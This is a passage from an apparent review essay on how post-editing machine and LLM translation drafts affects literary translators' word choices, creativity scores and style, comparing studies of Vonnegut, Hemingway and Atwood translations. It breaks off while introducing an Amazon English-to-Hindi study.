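| Post-edited | Una specie di manuale a poco prezzo per raggiungere l'illuminazione… | A kind of low-priced manual for reaching enlightenment… |
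| From scratch | Uno scadente manuale di auto rivelazione per gonzi. | A shoddy manual of self-revelation for suckers. |

In the English, "some" and "cheap" express contempt. The machine translation rendered "some" as "una specie di" ("a kind of") and "cheap" as a word about price. The post-editor kept "una specie di manuale" and replaced the word for "cheap" with another word about price. The translator who worked from scratch chose the insulting "scadente".

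All four explanations fit this edit. The machine's phrase may have been the first to come to mind, or the post-editor may have stopped at the first acceptable version, looked for an insult and found none, or never asked whether "cheap" was an insult. The swap of one word for a near-synonym looks most like anchoring or a skipped search, but one sentence isn't enough evidence to tell. The version translated from scratch isn't better in every way, since it drops Nirvana.

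### What the keystrokes show

Records of typing and pausing come closer to what translators do before a sentence is finished. In the Vonnegut experiment, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral logged every keystroke of the four translators. Post-editing roughly halved the typing without saving any time: a paragraph took 220 seconds on average, compared with 216 from scratch. Pauses of more than a second fell from 13.4 to 10.1. These averages hide a large difference between the two languages:

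| Average per paragraph | Catalan, from scratch | Catalan, post-editing | Dutch, from scratch | Dutch, post-editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 196 | 166 | 236 | 274 |
| Keystrokes | 219 | 108 | 169 | 74 |
| Pauses | 13.6 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 11.2 |
| Edit rate against the machine's version (×100) | 62 | 55 | 59 | 42 |

When post-editing, the two Dutch translators typed less than half as much as they did from scratch but took 16% longer. They spent almost four seconds per keystroke, compared with about one and a half from scratch. Some of the time between keystrokes may have been idle, even though the researchers had removed nine paragraphs that the translators left open while doing something else. The rest presumably went on reading, comparing and hesitating.

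The two translators stayed close to the draft even though they spent a long time on it and thought little of it, which is hard to explain if translators simply keep what they like. Their behavior is consistent with anchoring, which doesn't depend on a good opinion of the starting point, and with that of the designers who copied flawed drawings. The translators' inexperience with post-editing could equally explain it.

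The figures for individual translators also need to be interpreted with caution. All four stayed closer to the machine's version when post-editing than when translating from scratch, by 7 to 19 points. But one Dutch translator came within 53 points of it from scratch, without having seen it, and one Catalan translator came within 52 while editing it. The languages and systems were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but some people's translations evidently resemble a machine's draft more than others' do. Each person also translated one half of the story and post-edited the other, so differences between the halves may explain part of an individual's gap.

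### Fewer pauses

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral argue that a pause in creative work may be time the translator spends looking for an idea, which Kussmaul calls incubation. On this reading, fewer pauses may mean that the translator has looked less. Researchers usually take pauses as a sign of mental effort, so they would normally take a drop in pauses to mean that the machine has made the work easier.

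A count of pauses can't show whether a draft only saved the translator effort or also kept them from finding a better word. A translator working from scratch might pause four times in a sentence, once before each phrase. With a draft on the screen, two of the phrases are fine, so the translator pauses only twice and saves some effort. But in one of the lost pauses, the translator might have rejected the first word that came to mind and found a better one, and the log would be the same either way.

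Translators may also pause less when post-editing partly because they type less. Toral, Wieling and Way (2018), in *Post-editing Effort of a Novel With Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, analysed the keystrokes from the *Warbreaker* experiment and found that the number of pauses rose and fell closely with the number of keystrokes, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. A pause is a gap between keystrokes, so people who type less have fewer opportunities to pause. The number of pauses would probably drop somewhat even if the translators thought exactly as hard as before.

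The length of the pauses is more informative, because it had no correlation with the amount of typing. These are the figures for translation from scratch and for post-editing the neural system's draft:

| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 503 | 685 |
| Keystrokes per character of English | 1.94 | 1.49 |
| Pauses per sentence | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Average pause | 2.2 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
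| Share of the time spent pausing | 63% | 65% |

Toral and colleagues counted every pause longer than 0.3 seconds, so their totals aren't comparable with those from the Vonnegut story. Translators paused less often when post-editing, but their pauses were a quarter longer. Multiplying the number of pauses by their length gives about 34 seconds of pausing per sentence when translating from scratch and about 25 when post-editing. Total working time fell by roughly the same proportion, so post-editors still spent about the same share of it stopping to think. Green and colleagues had also found fewer but longer pauses in post-editing with their Wikipedia sentences.

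During the longer pauses, a translator might have been searching for a better phrase or checking the machine's version against the English. The translators' keystrokes suggest a good deal of checking and repair. Post-editors of the neural draft typed 63% fewer letters, spaces and punctuation marks per character of the original than when they worked from scratch, but used the arrow keys and other navigation keys almost three times as often and deleted 72% more. Green and colleagues also noticed in their logs that people working from scratch clearly read, then typed, then revised, whereas post-editors mixed all three.

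### Thinking aloud

In *Quite puzzling when I first read it*, Kolb studied what translators think as they work, using Ernest Hemingway's "A Very Short Story", a 633-word text that leaves a great deal unsaid. Five professional literary translators translated it into German from scratch, and about ten years later five others post-edited a DeepL version. All ten recorded themselves thinking aloud as they worked.

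The story is about a wounded American soldier and a woman called Luz, who looks after him in a hospital in Padua. After they quarrel and part, Hemingway writes: "Luz went back to Pordenone to open a hospital." He never says whether Luz is a nurse or a doctor, or where she is from.

Several of the translators worried about this sentence at length. One wondered why a nurse would open a hospital at all, especially if she wanted to go to America as soon as possible. Another thought the usual German verb for "open" made it sound as if Luz had smashed a bottle of champagne against the building. Three debated whether the hospital was civilian or military and considered "Lazarett", the German word for a military hospital. The five final translations used four different verbs for "open", and three of the translations used "Lazarett".

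Three of the five post-editors read the English and DeepL's German and moved on, keeping its words for "open" and "hospital" and making at most a small change to another word. A fourth briefly considered "Lazarett" for "hospital" but left the sentence alone. Only the fifth objected to the verb and changed it, and nobody used "Lazarett".

A smaller example comes from the first paragraph, where "searchlights" come out over the town. They are an early hint of the war, a word Hemingway never uses. All five translators used the specific German word, "Suchscheinwerfer". DeepL had only "Scheinwerfer", which could be any strong lamp, even a headlight. Three post-editors kept it, and their recordings contain no sign of doubt. The missing part of the word just means "search", so they could almost certainly have thought of it. "Scheinwerfer" probably didn't look like a problem to them.

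These recordings are the best evidence that this search is missing. The post-editors mostly checked DeepL's wording, found it acceptable and asked fewer questions about the story than the translators did. For the most part they did not struggle against the wording, whereas the Leiden editors said they had struggled with idioms. The post-editors did not ignore the original. Reading the English aloud took up 16.8% of their recordings on average, compared with 13.3% for the translators, though they were often checking whether the German matched. Kolb concludes that the translators engaged with the original more deeply.

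Hemingway repeats "good-bye" three times in the parting scene, and most of the translators debated whether to keep the repetition. One eventually kept it because it showed that the soldier didn't want to leave. The post-editors also noticed the repetition, but they were more occupied with DeepL's mistake of leaving out the kiss.

The study has obvious weaknesses, since the two groups were different people, none of the post-editors had done the job before, and individuals varied a lot. When Kolb measured how much the finished texts differed from one another, the five post-edited versions were slightly more alike than the five translations (an average distance of 0.356 compared with 0.371), but the difference was not statistically significant. So the clear contrast in the Pordenone sentence nearly disappears over the whole story. The post-editor who changed DeepL's text the most also finished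 fastest, so heavy editing doesn't always require a long search.

### Don't translators start out literal anyway?

The main objection to this argument is that translators who work from scratch often begin with a literal version too, then loosen the wording as they revise. Translation scholars call this idea the *deliteralization hypothesis*. In Sonja Tirkkonen-Condit's version, the mind translates literally by default until an internal monitor detects a problem. If this is right, the machine has only done the clumsy first stage, and post-editors can loosen its draft as they would their own.

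In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) tested the idea on a large scale. They used 960 English passages, some of them literary, that people had translated into 54 languages. A different person then revised each translation. The researchers scored how literal each translation was before and after revision by combining six automatic measures, such as how many of its words line up with a word in the English and how similar the grammar is.

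When the revisers changed a passage, they made it less literal in 44.2% of cases and more literal in 29.1%. The remaining changes made no real difference to how literal it was. Revision therefore tends to make a text less literal, but it often does the opposite, especially in literary passages. Borg had also seen some of this in the translation into Maltese.

The revisers were slightly more likely to change a passage if it was literal, as they would have to be for the objection to hold. But the correlation was only 0.03, so literalness barely predicts whether a reviser will change a passage.

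All of these people were revising human translations, which Marmonier and colleagues point out were not first drafts. The translators had presumably removed their own clumsiest phrases before anyone else saw the text. A machine's draft may leave more to revise, since every system in the study translated more literally than the humans did, at least in its standard setting, although the best of the LLMs came close. The study therefore supports the general idea that people make drafts less literal when they revise them, but it doesn't show how much they do so with a machine's draft.

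The bed-wetting sentence shows that a post-editor can completely loosen a literal draft. In another of the Atwood examples, the post-editor moved further from the English than the colleague who translated from scratch. The colleague translated "She's got her own ideas" almost word for word as "Ha le sue idee", while the post-editor wrote "Abbiamo opinioni diverse sulla cosa" ("we have different opinions on the matter"). The machine's Italian had a mistake in its first word, so the post-editor had to stop there in any case.

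Tirkkonen-Condit's monitor may explain why translators don't loosen every literal phrase. If they loosen one only when something about it bothers them, they will change a grammatical error or an absurd idiom but leave "Scheinwerfer" as it is. In the Vonnegut experiment, all four translators ended up closer to the machine's version when post-editing than when translating from scratch. If they were loosening the machine's draft as they would their own, they stopped sooner.

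Post-editing also differs from revising a translator's own rough draft, which can look as unfinished as Hahn's did. A machine's draft is made up of complete sentences, and the post-editor has to decide which of them still need work.

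## Are post-edited translations less creative?

Most researchers who have counted creative solutions found fewer of them in post-edited translations than in translations from scratch. The gap varies a lot, and it almost disappeared in one study of post-edited drafts from large language models. Some of this variation comes from differences between the translators and between the drafts, and some comes from what the researchers chose to count.

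### Scoring the Vonnegut story

The Vonnegut experiment measured creativity in the most detail. It used "2BR02B", a 2,548-word story set in a future where people live forever, except that someone has to die for every child born. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral chose the story because it gives translators plenty of problems to solve. The text in their previous experiment relied more on action than on style.

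Each translator had post-edited one half and translated the other from scratch, so the researchers could join the halves into two complete versions in each language, one translated from scratch and one post-edited. Because both translators worked on both versions, a difference between the versions can't simply mean that one translator was better. The unedited machine translation served as a third version.

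Two researchers with experience as translators marked 185 *units of creative potential* in the English. These are passages that probably need more than routine translation, such as metaphors, puns, slang and cultural references.

Five literary translators, three for Catalan and two for Dutch, then reviewed all three versions without knowing how each was produced. They classified the translation of each unit as a reproduction of the English idea or image, an omission, a creative shift, or unacceptable. They also marked errors anywhere in the text, counting one point for a minor error, five for a major one and 15 for a critical one. An exceptionally good solution earned a point of praise.

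Guerberof-Arenas and Toral combined all this into one score:

*creativity score = (creative shifts ÷ units − (error points − praise points) ÷ words in the original) × 100*

The Catalan version from scratch had 82 shifts in 185 units, or 44.3%. It had 31 error points and 5 points of praise, which leaves 26, or 1.0% of 2,548. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of 43. The table repeats the calculation for every version, using the reviewers' averages:

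| Version | Creative shifts | As % of 185 units | Error points minus praise | As % of 2,548 words | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, from scratch | 82 | 44.3 | 31 − 5 = 26 | 1.0 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 35.1 | 66 − 3 = 63 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine only | 15 | 8.1 | 416 − 0 = 416 | 16.3 | −8 |
| Dutch, from scratch | 79 | 42.7 | 75 − 31 = 44 | 1.7 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 34.1 | 221 − 8 = 213 | 8.4 | 25 |
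| Dutch, machine only | 26 | 14.1 | 528 − 1 = 527 | 20.7 | −7 |

(The Dutch post-edited version actually comes to 25.7.)

### Fewer shifts and more errors

Missing shifts account for about 9 points of the gap between translating from scratch and post-editing in both Catalan and Dutch. The extra errors in post-editing account for about 1.5 points in Catalan and 6.6 in Dutch.

The loss of shifts is therefore almost the same in the two languages, which is surprising because the Dutch pair stayed much closer to the machine's wording than the Catalan pair did. The Dutch translators evidently left more of the draft unchanged outside the marked units of creative potential, or made smaller changes to the units themselves.

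The Dutch translators' extra errors are harder to interpret. When they post-edited, their error points rose from 43 to 106 for inaccuracy and from 13 to 71 for poor style. Both translators were new to post-editing, and the machine's draft may have been worse than the Catalan one. The Dutch reviewers may also have been stricter, but that can't explain the whole rise, since the same two people also marked the version translated from scratch.

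Post-editors also raised the number of shifts in the Catalan draft from 15 to 65, closing about three-quarters of the gap with the 82 in the version translated from scratch. In Dutch, they closed about 70% of the gap. Most of the missing shifts were of one kind, in which the translator replaces the English solution with a different but equally specific one, such as a new metaphor. Translators working from scratch made 61 of these in Catalan and 42 in Dutch, compared with 49 and 32 when post-editing.

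The reviewers' general opinions agreed with the scores. All five thought the version translated from scratch was extremely good and the machine translation extremely bad. They placed the post-edited versions in between, with the Catalan one above the middle and the Dutch one below it.

### What one sentence earns

The Catalan post-edit of "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" means "Who would be happy in my place?" This example shows how the formula weighs novelty against mistakes.

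Each creative shift adds 0.54 points to the score because there are 185 units, but each error point subtracts only 0.04 because there are 2,548 words. Only one reviewer marked a major mistranslation, which added five error points and lowered the final score by 0.2 points. The other two marked only minor faults. All three had counted a creative shift, so the sentence raised the score under each reviewer's marks, even though it means the opposite of what Vonnegut's character asks.

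The machine's literal version, which kept the shoes, was credited with no creative shift, and every reviewer marked a major error. The post-edit is clearly better Catalan, so one would expect it to score higher. But a sentence that reverses the meaning shouldn't raise a translation's creativity score, because the definition also requires the solution to be acceptable.

Praise also has little effect on the score. A brilliant solution gets 0.54 points for being a shift, like any other, and another 0.04 for being brilliant. The Dutch reviewers gave 31 points of praise to the version translated from scratch and 8 to the post-edited one. Praise is arguably closer to what most people mean by creativity than the number of shifts, but this difference adds less than one point to the gap between the two versions' scores.

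### The study that found almost no gap

Castaldo and colleagues got a different result with Italian translations of Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake*. They gave four translators drafts by three language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained further on fiction. Two linguists marked the units and the shifts in the post-edited versions and in the translation from scratch.

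| Version | Share of units with a creative shift | Quality (COMET) | Creativity score | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.30 | 0.85 | 25.5 | 116 |
| Post-edited GPT-4 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 26.5 | 64 |
| Post-edited Mistral | 0.30 | 0.83 | 24.9 | 87 |
| Post-edited GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 20.1 | 120 |

Castaldo and colleagues conclude that language model drafts, once post-edited, can be about as creative as translations from scratch, and suggest that a more fluent draft may constrain the translator less.

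They calculated their score differently from the one for the Vonnegut story, however. They didn't have the time or money for reviewers to mark every error, so they used COMET, a program that estimates a translation's quality by comparing it with the original and a reference translation. They multiplied the share of shifts by the COMET figure and then by 100. For GPT-4, that is 0.32 × 0.83 × 100, or about 26.5.

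The COMET figures range only from 0.83 to 0.85, so multiplying by them lowers every score by about a sixth and barely changes the ranking. In practice, the score is a count of shifts. If the post-edited versions had contained many more mistranslations, as the Dutch Vonnegut did, the score would probably not have reflected most of them.

It's also unclear whether the editors or the machine made the shifts. The machine drafts of the Vonnegut story contained so few that most of those in the finished versions must have come from the editors. Castaldo and colleagues didn't score the unedited drafts, so GPT-4 may have supplied many of the shifts in its version. A publisher might not mind, because the finished text would be as free as one translated from scratch. But translators complain that post-editing limits what they can come up with themselves, and a score that includes the model's ideas doesn't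 measure that.

In at least one sentence, the post-editor introduced the creative shift. Atwood invents the word "pleeblands" for the cities outside the corporate compounds. Mistral translated it as the ungrammatical "le plebe" (roughly "the plebs"). The post-editor changed this to "terre di plebelandia" ("lands of Plebland"), while the colleague who translated from scratch invented "plebopoli", which sounds like a Greek city of plebs. Castaldo and colleagues point out that a failed neologism forces the translator to invent something. This fits the idea that translators start looking for alternatives when the draft is obviously wrong, and it means that a bad draft can sometimes lead to more creative shifts.

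Castaldo and colleagues write that translating from scratch took the longest, but in their table, post-editing the GPT-3.5 draft took slightly longer. Post-editing it also produced the fewest shifts. Post-editing the other two drafts saved time.

### A larger gap with GPT-4o

In *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) returned to the original formula and used a newer draft. They mainly wanted to know whether software can judge literary translation, but they needed translations that people had scored. They chose six texts, each under 200 words: a poem, a passage from a short story and a passage from a thriller in English, and one of each in Russian.

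GPT-4o wrote the drafts in March 2025. The researchers had tried several systems and many prompts before settling on one that asked for a creative translation and described the author, the style and the context. Four professional literary translators, who had each translated at least a dozen novels, translated half of their texts from scratch and post-edited the other half. They received the full rate for both.

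| Language pair | From scratch | Post-edited | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dutch | 62.2 | 28.9 | −15.9 |
| English to Catalan | 30.0 | 15.2 | −31.6 |
| Russian to Dutch | 60.1 | 32.2 | −50.8 |

The post-edited versions scored about half as high as the versions translated from scratch. There was no discount for post-editing that could explain the difference, and the machine draft was about as good as the researchers could make it at the time.

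One English sentence reads "Sally had emerged from her book". GPT-4o translated this into Catalan as she "had come out" of it. The translator working from scratch wrote that she "had lifted her head", which counted as a creative shift. The post-editor replaced the machine's verb with "havia emergit", the direct equivalent of "had emerged", which brought the translation even closer to the English.

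Most of the gap came from shifts like this. The versions translated from scratch had 103 shifts in 188 units, the post-edited versions had 66 and the unedited drafts had 35. The difference in the overall score was statistically significant, but the difference in shifts alone was not (p = .11, so chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine).

That test may be too cautious because it treats the two sets of translations as unrelated, although each text appears in both. When the translations are paired by text, the one from scratch has more shifts in all nine pairs. If the method made no difference, that would happen only about once in 500 tries. The nine pairs aren't fully independent, since the same four people produced them and the three English texts appear twice, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

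The error counts are weaker evidence because the translators marked the errors in one another's work. The person who had translated a text from scratch always marked its post-edited version, and someone who has just translated a poem may judge a colleague's solutions harshly. Three doctoral students classified the shifts, so this possible bias couldn't have affected that part of the score.

Gerrits and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the quality figure in the Atwood study. They ran nine automatic measures on their translations, and none closely matched the professionals' judgements. The best correlations were 0.39 with errors and 0.2 with creative shifts. In two of the three language pairs, COMET rated the unedited machine translation above the post-edited one, although the professionals had rated it far lower.

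### Comparing the shifts

The formulas differ between the studies, but the share of units with a creative shift is available for all of them:

| Text and language | Draft | From scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vonnegut, Catalan | Neural system trained on novels | 44% | 35% |
| Vonnegut, Dutch | Neural system trained on novels | 43% | 34% |
| Atwood, Italian | GPT-3.5 | 30% | 24% |
| Atwood, Italian | Mistral-7B, trained on fiction | 30% | 30% |
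| Atwood, Italian | GPT-4 | 30% | 32% |
| Six short texts, Dutch and Catalan | GPT-4o | 55% | 35% |

Most of the post-edited figures fall between 30% and 35%, while the figures for translation from scratch range from 30% to 55%. So the Atwood study may have found no gap because its translators made relatively few shifts when working from scratch, rather than because post-editors of GPT-4 were unusually free.

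This comparison is rough because different people marked the units in each study, and an annotator who marks many easy passages will lower both percentages. Italian translators may also have had less need to depart from the English in this novel. But the table gives little evidence that drafts by language models let post-editors make more shifts than drafts by older systems did.

### Students and subtitles

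Results from students are more mixed. In *Would MT kill creativity in literary retranslation?* (Şahin and Gürses, 2019), 21 final-year translation students in Turkey translated one short excerpt from *Robinson Crusoe* from scratch and post-edited a Google Translate version of another. The researchers looked at six expressions in each excerpt and found a higher share of creative solutions in the translations from scratch.

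The clearest example is the opening, "I was born", which Google translated as "doğdum". All the students who post-edited that excerpt kept the word, but only two of the ten who translated it from scratch used it.

However, "doğdum" is the normal Turkish for "I was born", so a student who leaves it unchanged has done nothing wrong. Şahin and Gürses define a creative solution as one that goes beyond the literal and differs from the machine's. This definition largely guarantees the result, because a post-editor gets no credit for keeping a good, free solution from the draft. The students were also working with a poor draft by today's standards, since Google mistranslated nine of the 12 expressions.

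Guerberof-Arenas, Valdez and Dorst (2024), in *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?*, found that students were more creative when they translated from scratch but made significantly fewer errors when they post-edited. The professionals who translated the Vonnegut story, however, made more errors when they post-edited. A machine draft can prevent mistakes that a beginner would make but an experienced translator wouldn't.

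Sarımehmet and Kırca (2026), in *Narrating Creativity*, compared two groups of Turkish students learning to subtitle, one that practised translating from scratch and one that practised post-editing. The groups' overall creativity scores didn't differ significantly. As in the other student study, the translation group made more shifts and the post-editing group made fewer errors, but both differences stemmed from gaps that existed before the training. Both groups produced more acceptable subtitles after the training, but only the translation group significantly improved its overall creativity score. Subtitles also have to fit the screen and the time available, which limits the translator's freedom whatever the method.

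### Literal solutions without a score

A simpler approach is to ask how often translators choose a literal solution, without trying to measure creativity. Macken, Ruffo and Daems (2025), in *The Role of Translation Workflows in Overcoming Translation Difficulties*, did this with Dutch translations of three very short stories by the American writer B. J. Novak. Experienced literary translators produced nine versions of each story. Three translators worked in Microsoft Word, three used translation software that split the text into segments, and three post-edited a DeepL draft. A translation student then classified how each version dealt with 137 difficult passages.

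The post-edited versions contained the highest proportion of literal solutions. The versions made with translation software were freer, which suggests that the machine draft itself leads to more literal translation, apart from any effect of the sentence-by-sentence layout that many translators dislike.

In one of the stories, a place is "about fifty minutes outside of Rome by car". DeepL translated this almost word for word, and the post-editor turned it into natural Dutch meaning "some fifty minutes' drive from Rome", without adding anything from elsewhere in the story. A translator working in Word reversed the direction and named the town mentioned earlier in the story, writing "From Rieti it was about fifty minutes' drive to Rome".

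The effect varied. In one of the three stories, translators mostly chose literal solutions whatever method they used, and some post-editors made much bigger changes than others. Macken, Ruffo and Daems conclude that the text and the individual translator matter as well as the method. A different person produced each version of a story, and with three translators per method, one cautious person can affect the result quite a lot.

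### How good is the measure?

All of the creativity scores depend on someone first deciding which passages need creativity, and people disagree about this. The two researchers who marked the Vonnegut story agreed on only 77 of the 185 units, but they kept the others too, partly because Catalan and Dutch may pose different problems.

The number of units also affects how much errors matter. The Vonnegut story had one unit for every 14 words, so one shift offset almost 14 error points. The texts that Gerrits and colleagues used had about one for every eight words, so one shift offset only about eight error points. If the researchers had kept just the 77 units they agreed on, one shift would have offset 33 error points, or more than two critical errors. These ratios result from how many passages the annotators underlined, not from a deliberate choice.

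The reviewers of the Vonnegut story often disagreed about errors as well. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For errors, kappa ranged from 0.14 to 0.50, and five of the six values were below 0.40, which the researchers count as poor. Agreement on shifts was better, at 0.37 to 0.53. I would not put much weight on the difference between, say, 41 and 43. The order of the three versions is more reliable, because it was the same for every reviewer.

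The scores for professionals also come from very few translators, four each in the Vonnegut experiment, the Atwood study and the tests with GPT-4o. Samples this small can show that the same gap recurs across experiments, but not how large it is for translators in general.

The most serious objection is that a departure from the literal may not be creative. "In my place" counted as a creative shift in the Catalan translation of Vonnegut, but it's an ordinary expression. When the reviewers corrected the machine's sentence about shoes, two of the three wrote "in my place" and the third wrote "in my situation". Gerrits and colleagues' examples of "cultural" creative shifts include converting feet into metres and changing an American second floor to a European first floor. These changes are correct, but any competent translator would make them.

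A literal solution can also take a lot of thought. The translator who debated Hemingway's three good-byes and kept them would get no credit on this measure, because keeping them would count as a reproduction. "Had lifted her head" counted as a shift, although it loses the image of someone emerging from a book as if from under water.

The measure is based on the work of the translation scholar Gerrit Bayer-Hohenwarter. According to Macken, Ruffo and Daems, she found that translators often make shifts where a nearly literal version would have worked, and she warned that more shifts don't necessarily make a better translation. Knowing when to make one matters more, and the scores capture that judgement only indirectly, through the errors and the praise.

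The counts are good evidence that post-edited translations stay closer to the original's wording and images. To conclude that they are less creative, we also need the reviewers' opinions. In the Vonnegut experiment, those opinions supported that conclusion. Reviewers preferred the version translated from scratch in both languages, and in Dutch they also gave it far more praise.

### Would a better draft close the gap?

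Newer systems may produce less literal drafts. Macken, Ruffo and Daems found that GPT-4o's translations of the Novak stories had fewer literal solutions than DeepL's, and they suggest that post-editing such a draft might lead to a freer translation. The GPT-4o results above are discouraging on this point, but that model is now old.

*Beyond Reproduction* (Zhang, Eger and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited translations of passages from classic English novels by 23 language models, including GPT-5.1. The creativity score is the number of creative shifts minus the number of unacceptable solutions, divided by the number of units, so it runs from −1 to 1. In Chinese, human translations scored 0.246. The best model, Mistral-Large, reached 0.167, and only two others scored above 0.1. The researchers tried several sets of instructions, but the remaining models' best scores were between −0.10 and 0.03.

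Another language model assigned most of these labels, which is a reason for caution. When Gerrits and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to mark errors, it flagged 15 of the 38 solutions that professionals had singled out for praise. It also found about as many creative shifts in the machine translations as in those done from scratch. If the model that Zhang and colleagues used had a similar bias, the real gap between human and machine translations would be larger than their scores suggest.

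Human annotators also labelled a smaller sample. In Chinese, 21% of the human solutions were both highly creative and highly acceptable, compared with 2% for the three best models in that sample. In Dutch, the figures were 8% and almost none. But the Dutch annotator rated 40% of the models' solutions highly acceptable, compared with 32% of the human ones, possibly because some of the published translations were old. A post-editor working from a draft like this will find less to correct than the translators of the Vonnegut story did, but will still have to supply most of the inventive solutions.

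None of these studies had translators post-edit drafts from any model newer than GPT-4o, and more capable models have come out since. Future tests will need to score the draft before and after editing. Otherwise, post-editors who change very little will look creative if the model's draft already contains many good shifts.

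## Whose style is in the finished text?

Creativity scores cover the passages that most obviously call for invention. But much of a translator's style consists of small preferences that recur on every page, such as always using the same word for "why". To find out whether post-editing changes these too, some researchers compare many post-edited texts with translations from scratch, while others study one translator whose habits they already know.

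### Four measures of post-editese

Translations tend to differ slightly from texts that someone wrote in the same language to begin with. Their vocabulary is often plainer, and some of the original's grammar shows through. Linguists call this *translationese*. By analogy, *post-editese* means the features that are said to mark post-edited texts off from translations made from scratch. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, looked for it with four measures that a program can calculate:

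- *Lexical variety* is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words.
- *Lexical density* is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all the words. The rest are words like "the" and "of", which carry less information.
- *Length difference* is the gap in length between a sentence and its translation, divided by the length of the original sentence. A small figure means that the translation is about as long as the original.
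- *Word-class difference* concerns sequences such as pronoun, verb, adverb. Toral trained one statistical model on typical sequences in the source language and another on those in the target language. He then calculated how badly each model predicted the translation, and subtracted the second result from the first. A low figure means that the translation's grammar is relatively close to that of the source language.

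In the invented sentence "The old man closed the door and went to bed", nine of the ten words are different, so its lexical variety is 0.9. Six are nouns, verbs or adjectives, so its lexical density is 0.6. Changing "closed" to "shut" alters neither figure. But over a whole novel, a translator who alternates between the two words will score higher for variety than one who accepts "closed" every time.

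The fourth measure is easiest to picture in German. English sentences usually begin with the subject, but German sentences often begin with something else and put the subject after the verb. A German translation in which almost every sentence starts with its subject would look rather English.

Toral applied the measures to six sets of translations that other researchers had collected. The table gives the percentage by which the post-edited versions differed from the translations made from scratch:

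| Texts | Languages | Variety | Density | Length difference | Word-class difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, older systems | German to English | −2.1 | −1.0 | −38.5 | −13.8 |
| News, older systems | English to German | −1.8 | −2.5 | −33.4 | −11.3 |
| News, older systems | Spanish to German | −1.3 | −4.3 | −25.2 | −8.6 |
| Subtitles | English to German | −3.9 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −6.3 |
| Subtitles | English to French | −1.2 | −1.2 | +6.7 | −2.0 |
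| News, neural system | Chinese to English | −4.8 | −0.5 | −9.9 | −3.3 |

All but one of the 24 figures are negative, as expected if post-editing makes vocabulary plainer and keeps a translation closer to its source. In all six sets, the unedited machine output had even less lexical variety than the post-edited text. Toral attributes this to translation systems favouring whichever solution was most frequent in their training data. Post-editors restore some of the variety, but the draft primes them, so their vocabulary remains less varied than that of people translating from scratch.

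The comparison in the table is imperfect because the translations differ in more than whether they were post-edited. The largest differences come from the older news texts, where the translators working from scratch used a Czech original, while the machines and post-editors used German, English or Spanish versions. A translation from Czech will naturally match the length and grammar of a German text less closely than a translation from that German text does. In the subtitles, professionals did the post-editing, while the people translating from scratch could be volunteers. Toral suspects that volunteers translate more literally, which might explain the one positive figure.

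In both of those collections the editors also did only light post-editing, so they weren't supposed to polish the style. Only the Chinese news combines full post-editing, professionals doing both the translating and the post-editing, and source texts first written in Chinese. It shows the largest loss of variety in the table. For every 1,000 different words that translators working from scratch used, post-editors used about 950 in the same amount of text. The density hardly changed. The length figure means little here, because an English sentence has more than twice as many characters as the Chinese one, whoever translates it.

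The best-supported finding is a modest loss of variety, which need not make a translation worse. Toral points out that variety can conflict with consistency, at least in technical texts, and a novelist may also repeat a word on purpose. A translator who keeps all three of Hemingway's good-byes makes the text less varied, but may well be right to keep them.

Better systems don't necessarily fix this. In the subtitles, post-editors of neural drafts used a less varied vocabulary than post-editors of drafts from older statistical systems, even though the neural drafts followed the source language's word order less closely. Toral concludes that the problem originates in the systems and carries over into the post-edited text. His data are too old to include drafts by large language models.

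### A thriller and Wonderland

Several other studies found similar traces. Toral cites work by Oliver Čulo and Jean Nitzke, who found that the terminology in post-edited texts was less varied than in translations from scratch and closer to the machine's output. Michael Farrell compared Italian translations of short Wikipedia texts and found that the machine tended to use the most common of the possible solutions, and that post-edited versions partly shared this tendency. In 2022 Lise Volkart and Pierrette Bouillon studied real English-to-French translation jobs instead of texts made for an experiment, and also found that the post-edited texts had a poorer vocabulary and a lower density.

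Joke Daems, Orphée De Clercq and Lieve Macken reached a different result, which Toral also reports, with news articles in Dutch. They asked translation students and colleagues to pick out the post-edited articles, and trained a program to do the same using 55 features of the text. Neither the people nor the program could do so reliably. This result is broadly compatible with Toral's. A difference of a few per cent can be consistent over hundreds of sentences but too small to identify a single article, because individual translators and topics vary by more than that.

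None of these texts was fiction, but *Post-editese in Literary Translations* (Castilho and Resende, 2022) compared post-edited, machine and from-scratch Brazilian Portuguese translations of two English novels, Lewis Carroll's *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and Paula Hawkins's thriller *The Girl on the Train*. It found evidence of post-editese only in the thriller, where the post-edited versions were closer to the machine's output than to the translation from scratch.

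One of the paper's peer reviewers, who had helped introduce the idea of post-editese, was struck that the more creative text showed fewer signs of it. A likely reason is that a machine translates Carroll's puns and nonsense so badly that the editor has to start again, whereas it can translate many of a thriller's plain sentences acceptably. With only two books, the difference could also be a coincidence. If the pattern holds, the machine's style would survive most in crime and romance, the genres for which some publishers reserve post-editing because they think those books have less to lose.

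### Does the trace come from the draft?

Post-edited texts might resemble machine translation because post-editors work quickly and choose the obvious word that a machine would also produce. One way to test this is to compare an edited text with two machine translations, only one of which the editor saw. If obvious word choices explain the resemblance, the edited text should be about equally close to both.

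Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, made this comparison with English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon. They wanted to train a newer model on corrections that editors had made to an older system's drafts, and they needed to know how strongly the old drafts had shaped the corrections. They measured the edit rate between each of 24,220 edited segments and two machine versions of the same segment:

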